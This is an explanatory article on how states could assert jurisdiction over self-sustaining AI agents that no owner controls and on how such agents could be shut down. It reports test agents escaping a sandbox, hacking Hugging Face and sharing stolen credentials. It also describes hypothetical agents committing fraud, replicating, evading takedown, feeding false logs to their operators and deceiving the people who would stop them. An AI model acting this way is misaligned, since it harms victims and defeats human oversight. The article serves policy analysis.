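# Jurisdiction over AI agents that no state or owner controls

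## What is an AI agent that no one controls, and does one exist?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, sending messages and buying services. For almost every agent now in use, a person or company starts it, pays for the machines it runs on and can switch it off. An *ownerless agent* keeps itself running and pays its own costs, and no identifiable person, company or state can direct it or, acting alone, stop it altogether. Researchers and policy writers usually call such agents "self-sovereign" or "sovereign", terms from cryptocurrency circles.

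States normally stop a harmful machine by giving an order to whoever is responsible for it. If no one is responsible, they have to act against something else, such as the company whose computers run the program, or the program's money. Lawyers have dealt with masterless things before, most famously stateless ships, which belong to no country. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a stateless ship can sail on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, while a running program is almost always on a machine inside some state's territory.

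### Four features

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition so far, which has four parts. The agent works without a human supervising it in real time (operational independence). It can obtain, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between hosting companies, so that no single actor can easily shut it down (persistence, which other writers call distributed presence). It can also change its behaviour and tools when its surroundings change, for instance when a platform rewrites its rules (adaptive capability).

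A *copy* is one running instance of such an agent, and its *host* is the company or person whose machine runs it. A copy needs a model to run on. It may carry the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, or buy access to a model that a company operates. A copy that buys access is vulnerable to that company, which can cut it off, as well as to its host.

Qu and colleagues arrange agents on four levels, and each step up removes a way of stopping them. At the lowest level a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the money, and ends the agent by withdrawing them. An agent reaches the next level when it breaks even:

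$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is everything it spends over the same period on model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Money alone does not protect it. It still runs on one host, and the host can end it however full its wallet is. At the third level the agent replaces the copies it loses, and it survives as long as

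$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

that is, as long as new copies start faster than others remove old ones. The fourth level adds adaptation, so that the agent can keep this up when hosts and platforms change their defences.

Law matters to the second inequality because hosts, courts and police can eliminate an agent that nobody owns if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. If an agent starts one copy a week, authorities who remove two a week will eventually get rid of it, but they will fail if each removal requires a court order that takes three months. Speed therefore matters about as much as legal power, which is a problem because most of the available procedures are designed for a defendant who stays in one place.

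### Ownerless and rogue

An agent is *rogue* when it acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, maintains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this is different from having no owner. An ownerless agent might earn money honestly and legally, and an agent might go rogue without ever leaving its owner's computers. The July 2026 incident that brought the subject to public attention involved rogue agents that had an owner throughout.

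OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never meant to release. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. No human had told them to do this. Most already had the answer the test required and did not improve their score by continuing.

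Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical account, reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

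The legally important fact is that the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines the whole time. As Ball points out, the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on, so as a last resort an employee could have cut the power to the right machine. The company also had less drastic options. In a 28 July update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and blocked its own researchers from using it.

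OpenAI had the power to stop its agents but did not use it in time. The agents shared working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff made the connection a day later. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan conclude that OpenAI probably went about a week without knowing what its agents had done, in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

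Other companies then reviewed their own records. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during exercises meant to stay within a practice network. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) dates the earliest cases to April, three months before anyone outside heard of them. Meta made a similar admission. The evidence for Google DeepMind is thinner, because it comes from an AI-written blog post about a later CNAS report. The post, *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), lists the company among the four that disclosed such escapes over the summer.

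Each of these cases involved a company that could be named, sued and ordered to act. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) treats the OpenAI incident as proof of deep flaws in laboratory security and AI regulation. That seems right, but those flaws concern the supervision of owners. The incidents show that current agents can defeat barriers their makers trusted. They provide almost no evidence about whether an agent can keep operating without a maker.

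### Agents that pay for their own computing

Evidence on whether an AI agent that no one controls exists is patchy and has to come from agents that handle money. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, only partially self-sovereign ones.

Truth Terminal is the best known of these. It is a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, created by the researcher Andy Ayrey as a kind of performance art. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, recount that it solicited 50,000 dollars in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that its admirers launched a coin whose market value peaked at a billion dollars. This is a weaker example of self-support than it sounds, because the agent was given its money and did not earn it by selling anything, and its public existence depended on one company, X, which could have closed its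 account at any time.

Agents on the platform Spore.fun come closer to being outside anyone's control. They issue their own digital tokens, fund themselves with the proceeds and create more agents. Hu and Rong report that even the developers cannot shut down an agent once it is running. But most agents of this type have a single source of income, usually selling memecoins, and Qu and colleagues think that one change in a platform's policy could ruin them.

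Ordinary work is the more reliable source of income, if agents can get it. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week. They also cite a developer's estimate that a cheap model costs roughly one dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars for a week of continuous use. If the cheap model could have done the same work, that would leave a small surplus before the cost of tools and failed attempts. As evidence against agents' ability to earn a living, they cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result is now too old to be much evidence about the models of late 2026.

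Ball thinks the only natural limit on such agents is their running cost, since a copy that cannot pay for computing stops. He expects so many agents to compete for simple online work that it earns them barely enough to keep running, and he fears that many will turn to crime because it pays better. He does not claim to know how large the population would be.

By December 2026 nobody had publicly documented an agent with all four features, but one could exist undetected. Anthropic learned of its April incidents only because it searched its own logs in July. If an agent had no owner, no company would have a complete set of logs to search. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that methods for detecting a loss of control have fallen behind what the models can do.

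### Can an agent really be without an owner?

Ball thinks such agents are inevitable and says today's leading models may already have the necessary abilities. He is confident partly because he has met people, some of them rich, who told him they plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents.

CNAS took much the same view in its autumn 2026 report *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, with Egan and Caleb Withers. Its best-known sentence, as quoted by Hermes, is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." *Sovereign Agents* distinguishes a *persistent* agent, which has escaped human control but pursues a fixed task with an end, from a *sovereign* one, which pursues its own survival indefinitely. By that standard, the agents in the summer's incidents were persistent. The headline summary in Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign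 agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that go rogue on a task from agents that never stop.

The two definitions differ slightly. CNAS requires that the agent can revise its own goals, whereas Qu and colleagues deliberately study agents that keep the top-level goal their developer set. Suppose a developer tells an agent to earn money indefinitely, then dies, and the agent keeps doing so for years. Qu and colleagues would count it as self-sovereign, but CNAS would not. The difference matters little to a state that wants to stop the agent, because somebody has to switch off the same machines either way.

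Another objection is that talk of independent agents excuses their makers. An article in The National Interest (2026) complains that AI companies describe break-outs as things that happened to them. But someone at OpenAI lowered the safety limits for the test, and people designed the closed environment and supplied the tool the agents used to reach the internet. OpenAI's own findings support this objection. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than a hundred. If anyone had turned on its monitoring system for the runs that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, the system would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand.

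The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on the incidents that have happened so far. But their argument is about who is to blame for what an agent has already done. Every ownerless agent will also have had a maker, who may be dead, bankrupt or anonymous, or may be fully liable in court yet unable to call the agent back. Hayum and colleagues expect sovereign agents and would still hold the people who release them liable. The sceptics should also welcome a warning from Qu and colleagues that people could use full legal personhood for agents to shift blame for the harm they cause onto a machine.

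Hu and Rong argue that an agent's independence depends less on the agent than on the infrastructure it runs on. On an ordinary cloud service, even a very capable agent can be autonomous but not sovereign, because the cloud company can shut it down. On networks that spread the work over many volunteers' machines and hide it from the machines' owners, there may be no single party that can shut the agent down. They call the result diffused accountability. The cable operator is not responsible for the traffic, the network is not responsible for the programs, and the owner of each machine cannot see what it is running.

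This is a persuasive description of who will accept responsibility, but it proves less about who could act. A machine's owner who cannot inspect a program can still unplug the machine, and Hu and Rong note that the underlying cables and data centres are subject to national jurisdiction. But the owner doesn't know which machine to unplug and has no reason to do it unasked. It falls to a state to provide the information and the reason, if some state has the legal power.

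### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers call that power jurisdiction, and they divide it into three because a state often has one part without the others.

*Jurisdiction to prescribe* is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct or things. This power can reach people outside the state's territory. For example, the United States requires its citizens to file American tax returns even if they live and work in Paris.

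*Jurisdiction to adjudicate* is the power of a state's courts to decide a case. In many countries, a woman who buys a faulty washing machine from a foreign online shop can sue the shop in her home town, and the judge can rule against it even if it has never had a physical presence there.

*Jurisdiction to enforce* is the power to act physically or technically, by arrest, seizure or shutdown. City police may tow a badly parked car, but if the driver parks across the border, they may not tow it there, even if he owes them fines, unless the neighbouring state agrees.

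An ownerless agent mainly poses a problem for the third kind of jurisdiction, enforcement. A parliament can ban such agents and a judge can rule against one, but the agent will keep running until someone with authority over the machine turns it off.

### An agent with four copies

In a hypothetical case, a small company builds an agent and gives it the goal of supporting itself through online work. The company then fails and a court dissolves it. Its former directors have no password that would let them direct the agent or switch it off. The agent keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which no bank administers and which anyone with the secret key can control. All copies of the agent can spend from it. The agent does bookkeeping and translation for a while, then turns to fraud because it pays better, and people in several countries lose their savings.

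In a hypothetical case, four copies of an AI agent are running. Copy A is at a large cloud company, in a state whose government wants the agent stopped and has the lawyers and technicians to do it. Copy B is at a hosting firm in a state that also wants the agent stopped, but no statute there lets an official order a shutdown, and the police have nobody trained to carry one out. Copy C is in a state that refuses all requests. Copy D must also be on a machine, very probably in some state's territory, but nobody knows which state.

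If the first state acts this afternoon, copy A will be gone by evening, but any of the other three copies can then pay for a replacement from the wallet.

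## Which states have jurisdiction over a copy while it runs?

The state that hosts copy A may switch it off, but it may not switch off copies B and C, which are hosted elsewhere, even though they run the same program and rob the same people. The best-known statement of the rule behind this difference is in a judgment about a shipping accident.

### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus struck the Turkish ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

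France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the trial, while Turkey argued that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the judges split evenly, and the court's president cast the deciding vote for Turkey. The court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. It also held that, within its own territory, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to people, property and acts abroad.

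So a state's jurisdiction to enforce ends at its border, while its jurisdiction to prescribe and to adjudicate often extends beyond it. Turkey could exercise all three kinds because Demons came ashore in a Turkish port. If the Lotus had sailed home instead, Turkey could still have made his conduct a crime, but its police could not have gone to France to arrest him.

The judgment's ban on states using power abroad is still accepted law. Its broad permission to make law about foreign events is more contested, and many governments and lawyers now think a state needs a genuine connection to those events first. States also reversed the result for collisions by treaty. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), only the state that registered the ship (the flag state) or the accused officer's own state may now prosecute.

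### Five connections to one fraud

Lawyers usually accept five connections to a state as grounds for its jurisdiction, some more readily than others. Suppose that copy B sends a false invoice to a Turkish citizen who lives in Portugal, that she pays it, and that the former directors of the company that built the agent are Canadian.

The host state of copy B has the clearest claim, because the fraud began on a machine inside its territory. It can regulate things there as well as people, so it could ban running the program, or let officials seize the machine, without first finding a culprit.

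Portugal can claim jurisdiction based on effects, because the victim lost the money there. The court decided the Lotus case on this ground. It observed that many countries treat an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, and especially its effects, occurred there, and it knew of no government that had protested. The court had to treat the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, an idea that lawyers have since largely dropped, but Portugal doesn't need that step because the victim was in Lisbon. The claim gets weaker as the harm spreads. If the agent had only pushed down the world price of translation, nearly every state could point to some effect.

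Canada can apply its criminal law to Canadians wherever they are, so it may be able to prosecute the directors for building and releasing the agent. It cannot prosecute the agent on that basis, because the agent is not a person and has no nationality. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as a legal actor and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. They expect the link between an agent and those people to weaken as the agent produces offspring, changes its strategies and drifts away from its original design. Canada could therefore convict a director if it could prove the connection, but copy B would go on sending invoices. A legislature could give agents a legal identity, so that a court could fine one or order it to carry insurance. The agent might then have a home state, as a company does, but someone would still have to find the machine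 it runs on.

Turkey's claim rests on the nationality of the victim. Its 1926 penal code let it try a foreigner who harmed a Turk abroad, if the offence carried at least a year in prison and the offender was arrested in Turkey. The Permanent Court of International Justice declined to rule on whether the victim's nationality is enough by itself, because the effects on the Turkish ship were enough to decide the case. States now accept this ground more readily for terrorism than for ordinary crime, so a claim based on one false invoice would be weak. The old code is also hard to apply to software, because it was written for a foreigner whom the police can arrest.

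A state may also protect itself against foreign acts that threaten its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency. Defrauding private savers does not qualify. If the agent started to forge Turkish passports or broke into a ministry's computers, Turkey would have a much better claim. (Universal jurisdiction, which lets any state try a few grave crimes such as piracy, needs no connection at all, but it does not extend to ordinary fraud.)

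One invoice therefore gives two states strong grounds to apply their law to the fraud. A third state has a claim against the people who built the agent, and a fourth has an arguable claim. These claims can coexist, but only the host state has any power over the machine.

### Why the cloud has no high seas

On land, a program has no equivalent of the high seas, because the building that houses its processors stands in some state's territory. A copy that moves from Frankfurt to Singapore passes directly from German territorial jurisdiction to Singapore's. Its weights may cross an ocean by cable, but the program does not run in the cable. The main exception is Antarctica, where a treaty freezes territorial claims, but it has no commercial hosting industry.

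Each of the four copies is subject to the law of its host state and probably to the laws of several other states. Hu and Rong, however, report an argument from earlier work with a colleague that agents on borderless networks escape territorial jurisdiction because no single nation's laws fully apply to them. This is right if it means that no single state can lawfully remove all four copies, but it does not follow that the copies are outside the law.

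Too few states have both the jurisdiction to enforce and the ability and will to use it. Portugal has victims and a motive to act but no authority over the machine, while the host states of copies B and C have that authority but cannot or will not use it. A new treaty declaring ownerless agents illegal everywhere would add to states' jurisdiction to make law, which they already have in abundance.

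The argument depends on two assumptions, that every copy runs on an identifiable machine and that every machine is under some state's jurisdiction. In five situations, one of these assumptions may not hold.

### Copies in unknown places

Copy D hides its location, for instance by sending its traffic through relays that conceal its internet address. Its host state has full authority over the machine but does not know that the copy is running there. Others know that the agent exists but do not know which state to ask for help.

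Police in another state might be able to disable copy D by sending it a command, without learning where it is. There is a practical case for letting them, since they cannot ask for consent from a state they cannot identify, and making them wait rewards whoever hides best. However, the ban in the Lotus judgment depends on where the power takes effect, and the court made no exception for a state that does not know where that is. Some countries' courts can issue a warrant for a machine in an unknown place, but a domestic warrant does not supply a foreign state's consent.

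A warship that meets an unmarked vessel knows where the vessel is but has to find out whether any state is responsible for it. Police who trace copy D may not know which state the machine running it is in, but they can be nearly certain that it is in some state's territory. If it isn't in their own, they are probably acting in another state's. Their ignorance may excuse them, or persuade the other government not to complain, but it does not make the machine legally equivalent to a ship on the high seas.

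### Split models and household devices

A model can be split across several machines. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers ran one small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. If the boxes were in five different countries, each country would have territorial jurisdiction over part of the model.

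If a model is split across boxes in five states and needs every part to work, any one of those states can stop it by unplugging its own box. The agent can protect itself by keeping duplicates of each part elsewhere. The authorities can still stop it if they remove every duplicate of just one part faster than the agent can replace them.

Large numbers of complete copies in people's homes would be harder to deal with. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect that small models may be able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes within months. In their tests, a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them.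 GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would catch up by the end of 2026.

Critics object that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that none of this amounts to self-replication. These are fair objections to the evidence for a self-spreading agent, but they matter less to the legal point, which depends only on a model being able to run on such devices.

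Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days and point out that there would be no central place to shut such an agent off. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. Each would still be on a computer in somebody's home, and the state where that home is would have every right to act. But states would have to reach about a thousand householders, most of whom would not know they were hosting a copy.

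### Machines whose owners cannot see inside

*Confidential computing* uses a sealed area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, to hide a program and its data from the machine's owner. Intel, ARM and AMD sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia has extended it to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models. *Decentralised computing* networks, such as io.net and Phala, pay many independent owners in digital tokens for the use of their hardware. An agent can combine the two by renting a trusted execution environment on a stranger's machine.

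The owner of the machine running a sealed copy can still unplug it, although Hu and Rong doubt that anyone could obey an order to end such an agent. Sealing is a serious problem because it hides the evidence an official would want before giving that order, but the copy is still in the host state's territory.

Their doubt is better founded for the blockchain, the shared ledger that holds the agent's money and coordinates its hosting. Thousands of computers around the world keep the same ledger and repeat the same instructions. A state with complete jurisdiction over the computers within its borders can shut them all down and achieve almost nothing, because the ledger will keep running elsewhere. Even a large group of states may be unable to stop it, whereas one willing state may be enough to stop a model split into essential parts.

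### Data centres at sea

In October 2023 a company called Del Complex announced that it would escape American and European AI rules by putting a data centre in international waters. Its "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster" was supposedly a barge that would be a sovereign state, with its own security force and 10,000 Nvidia chips, then worth about 300 million dollars.

The barge was not a serious project. VICE's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* showed that Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation" and sold digital collectibles and clothing. Sterling Crispin, an artist who had promoted it, answered the magazine's questions in character. Techopedia found that the pictures of the barge were altered photographs of a floating power plant that Siemens Energy had built for the Dominican Republic. Several technology sites had reported the plan as fact.

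McDonough Monroy, a researcher at Ghent University's Maritime Institute, analysed the legal status of an offshore facility that turned out to be invented, but the analysis is still useful. A barge that can navigate is arguably a ship, and the state whose flag it flies has jurisdiction over it. If it flies no flag, it is stateless, and foreign warships have a right of visit, meaning they may board and check it. A fixed or drifting platform that is not a ship would count as an artificial island or installation, under the jurisdiction of the state that deploys it. Calling the facility a country would not change who has jurisdiction, and no state has ever recognised Sealand, the self-declared principality on an old British platform in the North Sea.

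McDonough Monroy also points out that UNCLOS has provisions for ships without a nationality, but none for an artificial island on the high seas that no state built or deployed. An ownerless agent on an abandoned island of that kind would be the closest thing in computing to a stateless ship.

Real projects have now followed the hoax. Panthalassa, a company from Portland, Oregon, has built Ocean 3, a 52-metre steel vessel that carries GPUs, makes electricity from waves, steers itself without an engine and sends data by satellite. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reported on 4 December 2026 that the vessel had reached its last stop before going to sea. It should generate about 30 kilowatts, roughly what three large AI servers use. That is very little for a data centre, but it could be plenty for a copy of an agent. A commercial version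 with about 200 kilowatts should follow in 2027.

Panthalassa reportedly needs no construction permit for the vessel because it isn't anchored. But the company is American, with investors and an office, and whichever state registers or deploys the vessel will have jurisdiction over it on the high seas.

Most other projects are either less advanced or closer to land. The Scottish company Mocean Energy wants to put servers on wave-powered floats far offshore, but its trial unit produced only about 10 kilowatts (TechSpot, *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters*, 2026). DeepGreen has applied for permits to study seabed sites off Maine and Alaska, and the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans a data centre on a ship moored in port. Samsung Heavy Industries is finishing the basic design of a much larger floating data centre, possibly with two 50-megawatt units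 (Slashdot, *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center*, 2026). China already has commercial undersea data centres off Hainan and Shanghai (Data Center Frontier, *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*). A machine in a port or in coastal waters is in the coastal state's territory, just as it would be on land.

### Data centres in orbit

Like the high seas, outer space belongs to no state, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim any of it. But under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object, such as a satellite, keeps jurisdiction and control over it wherever it goes. The International Bar Association's *In orbit* therefore takes the state of registry as the starting point for orbital data centres.

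Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* compares this state to a ship's flag state and proposes that regulators read its jurisdiction as covering the software and data on board as well as the hardware. The proposal would settle some arguments about privacy and export controls. It would add little to the power to stop an agent, because a state that controls a computer can have it switched off regardless of which law governs the data on it.

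Other lawyers see more confusion. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warns of a "jurisdictional mirage", in which the United States controls the hardware of an American satellite while other states' data laws apply to the data it holds. Jones Walker, a law firm, imagines China and Russia asserting their laws each time a satellite passes overhead. These conflicts are real but concern jurisdiction to prescribe, like the overlapping claims over copy B's invoice. A satellite in orbit is not in the territory of the country beneath it, so that country gains no power to shut it down when it passes overhead.

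A satellite that no state had registered would be a harder case, because no state would have jurisdiction over it under Article VIII. The states that launched it would still be liable for damage it caused.

Orbital computing exists on a small scale. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that the start-up Starcloud trained a language model in space in late 2025 and that Axiom Space launched its first dedicated data-centre units in January 2026. China has put AI computing on a satellite called Supercomputing-1 to process images of the Earth, though Uko considers it far from an orbital data centre (*China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*, 2026). According to Rojas (*Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026), Google launched a test satellite on 1 October with four of its own AI chips, mainly to see how they withstand launch,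 radiation and extreme temperatures.

SpaceX plans to put far more computing power in orbit. In 2027 it intends to launch satellites carrying Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, a system with 72 GPUs (Udinmwen, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*, 2026). In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch a million data-centre satellites. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) reports that environmental and scientific groups petitioned the commission in July to pause such applications. Because SpaceX needs permission, a state can refuse these machines at the outset.

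That state could not easily send an officer aboard later, so it would have to order the operator to transmit a shutdown command from the ground. If the copy had taken over the satellite's controls and ignored the command, the operator could still try to cut the satellite's communications. If that worked, the copy might keep running on solar power for years, but it could not earn money, pay for anything or copy itself to another machine.

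## Can a government order hosting companies to switch an agent off?

Copy A runs at a large cloud company, in a state that has full legal authority to stop it. Suppose this state is the United States and an investigator has traced a false invoice to one of the company's internet addresses. The government can ask the company to close the account, get a court order, use emergency powers, or have someone cut the machine's network connection or electricity. Of these options, only a voluntary shutdown by the company is both fast and precise.

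### What a host can do on its own

Cloud companies' contracts let them cut customers off. Amazon Web Services, for example, may suspend an account at once, without first proving anything in court, if its use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose the company to liability. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler about a day after giving notice, and a federal judge refused to make it restore the service. Parler was back online with another host in February, and an agent with enough money to pay for new hosting could move much faster.

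A host also needs a reason to turn away a paying customer like Copy A. Suspicion that no human is behind the account is a weak reason, and evidence of fraud is a better one. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act adds some pressure, because a host that learns it is storing illegal content must act quickly or lose its protection from liability, but it is unclear whether a running program counts as illegal content.

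*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) offers some evidence on how often hosts step in. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and personally settled the hard cases. Nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm in 972 of them. Of the 241 stops, 34 came from platforms or cloud companies, 76 from other private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 32 from automatic cut-offs. Most of the incidents involve deepfakes, biased classification and similar harms, and very few involve software agents, so the figures are a poor guide to how a host would treat copy A. But they show that hosts sometimes act when no law compels them to.

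### Warrants and court orders

If the company declines, investigators can ask a judge for a search warrant to seize a machine used in a crime, but a cloud server usually runs programs for many customers at once. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of the hosting firm DigitalOne took three enclosures of servers from a data centre in Virginia, and several unrelated websites went offline. Copying the data instead would spare the other customers, but it would leave the agent running.

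An order to close one account does less damage. American courts can sometimes direct such an order at a bystander under the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other orders work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The company was close to the crime, because the suspects were using its lines, and helping cost it little. Copy A's host is in much the same position. But the Act only supports some other proceeding, so prosecutors would first need a valid warrant or a case, and the company that built the agent no longer exists. (Whether a court can proceed against the agent's money or machines themselves, including by forfeiture, is a separate question.)

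A judge can grant an urgent order within hours, without hearing the other side, but as Perez points out, this does not shorten the time needed to notice the threat, find the right machine and prepare the application. Contested cases take far longer. When LinkedIn blocked software that the company hiQ used to collect data from its pages, hiQ won an injunction against the block, and LinkedIn prevailed only after more than five years. An ownerless agent has nobody to bring such a case unless it finds a person or company to act for it, so an order against it might be unusually easy to get.

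### Six rungs and a leased data centre

The most detailed study of what happens if all this fails is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper of 28 October 2026 from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They rank cutting power as the most drastic of six responses because it costs the most and is the least precise.

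| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
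| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, building operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

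Their worked scenario shows how an agent could get past the lower rungs. A mid-sized firm licenses the closed weights of a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses equipment for many customers. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and rung 2 fails too because nobody has a complete list of them. It extracts payments that look like consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

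Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. With a moderately dangerous system, they would probably try to follow the law, and if the private firms did not cooperate, their realistic option would be to go to court.

Deciding to climb the ladder could itself take too long. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, its systems may be compromised, or the people involved may disagree about whether anyone has lost control. A capable agent could cause all of these failures on purpose by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise give the order. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, had already identified the problem of disagreement in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found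 no clear threshold in developers' safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises and better tracking of computing resources. Without a threshold, copy A's host could reasonably tell an official who called that it did not see an emergency.

The white paper identifies five reasons an order to cut power could fail, including hard-to-find machines, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which law and institution would apply. The machines are hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent can run in many buildings that are too small and ordinary to attract attention.

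### Cutting the network

Copy A could do little without a network connection, and if it rents access to a model over the internet, it would stop working altogether. If the government could disconnect it completely, that would be nearly as effective as shutting it down.

The American legal power for large-scale shutdowns is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the president to close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. A fraud by a bookkeeping agent would not meet that condition. Egypt showed in January 2011 that a government can cut off nearly a whole country from the internet by ordering a few providers to shut down, but the shutdown also disconnected banks, businesses and millions of ordinary users.

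More drastic measures would do more harm and might still fail. In a RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world, and none looked likely to be reliable. They were a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, and specialised AI tools to hunt it down. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which people could regain control by accepting extreme losses from cases in which they could not regain it at all, and recommends preparing for the second kind by reducing the number of things an AI could attack. Copy A is in neither group yet, because one company can still shut it down with little loss.

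### Cutting the electricity

American electricity law gives officials little help because it was designed to keep the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for instance, lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to connect their systems in an emergency. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules do not provide for a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away and needs to be disconnected at once. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

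Grid operators have limited powers over data centres even when electricity runs short. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed in August 2026 that data centres switch to their own generators when supplies get dangerously low. According to a Reuters report on Slashdot, PJM said it had no authority to reduce their power itself and would need others to cooperate.

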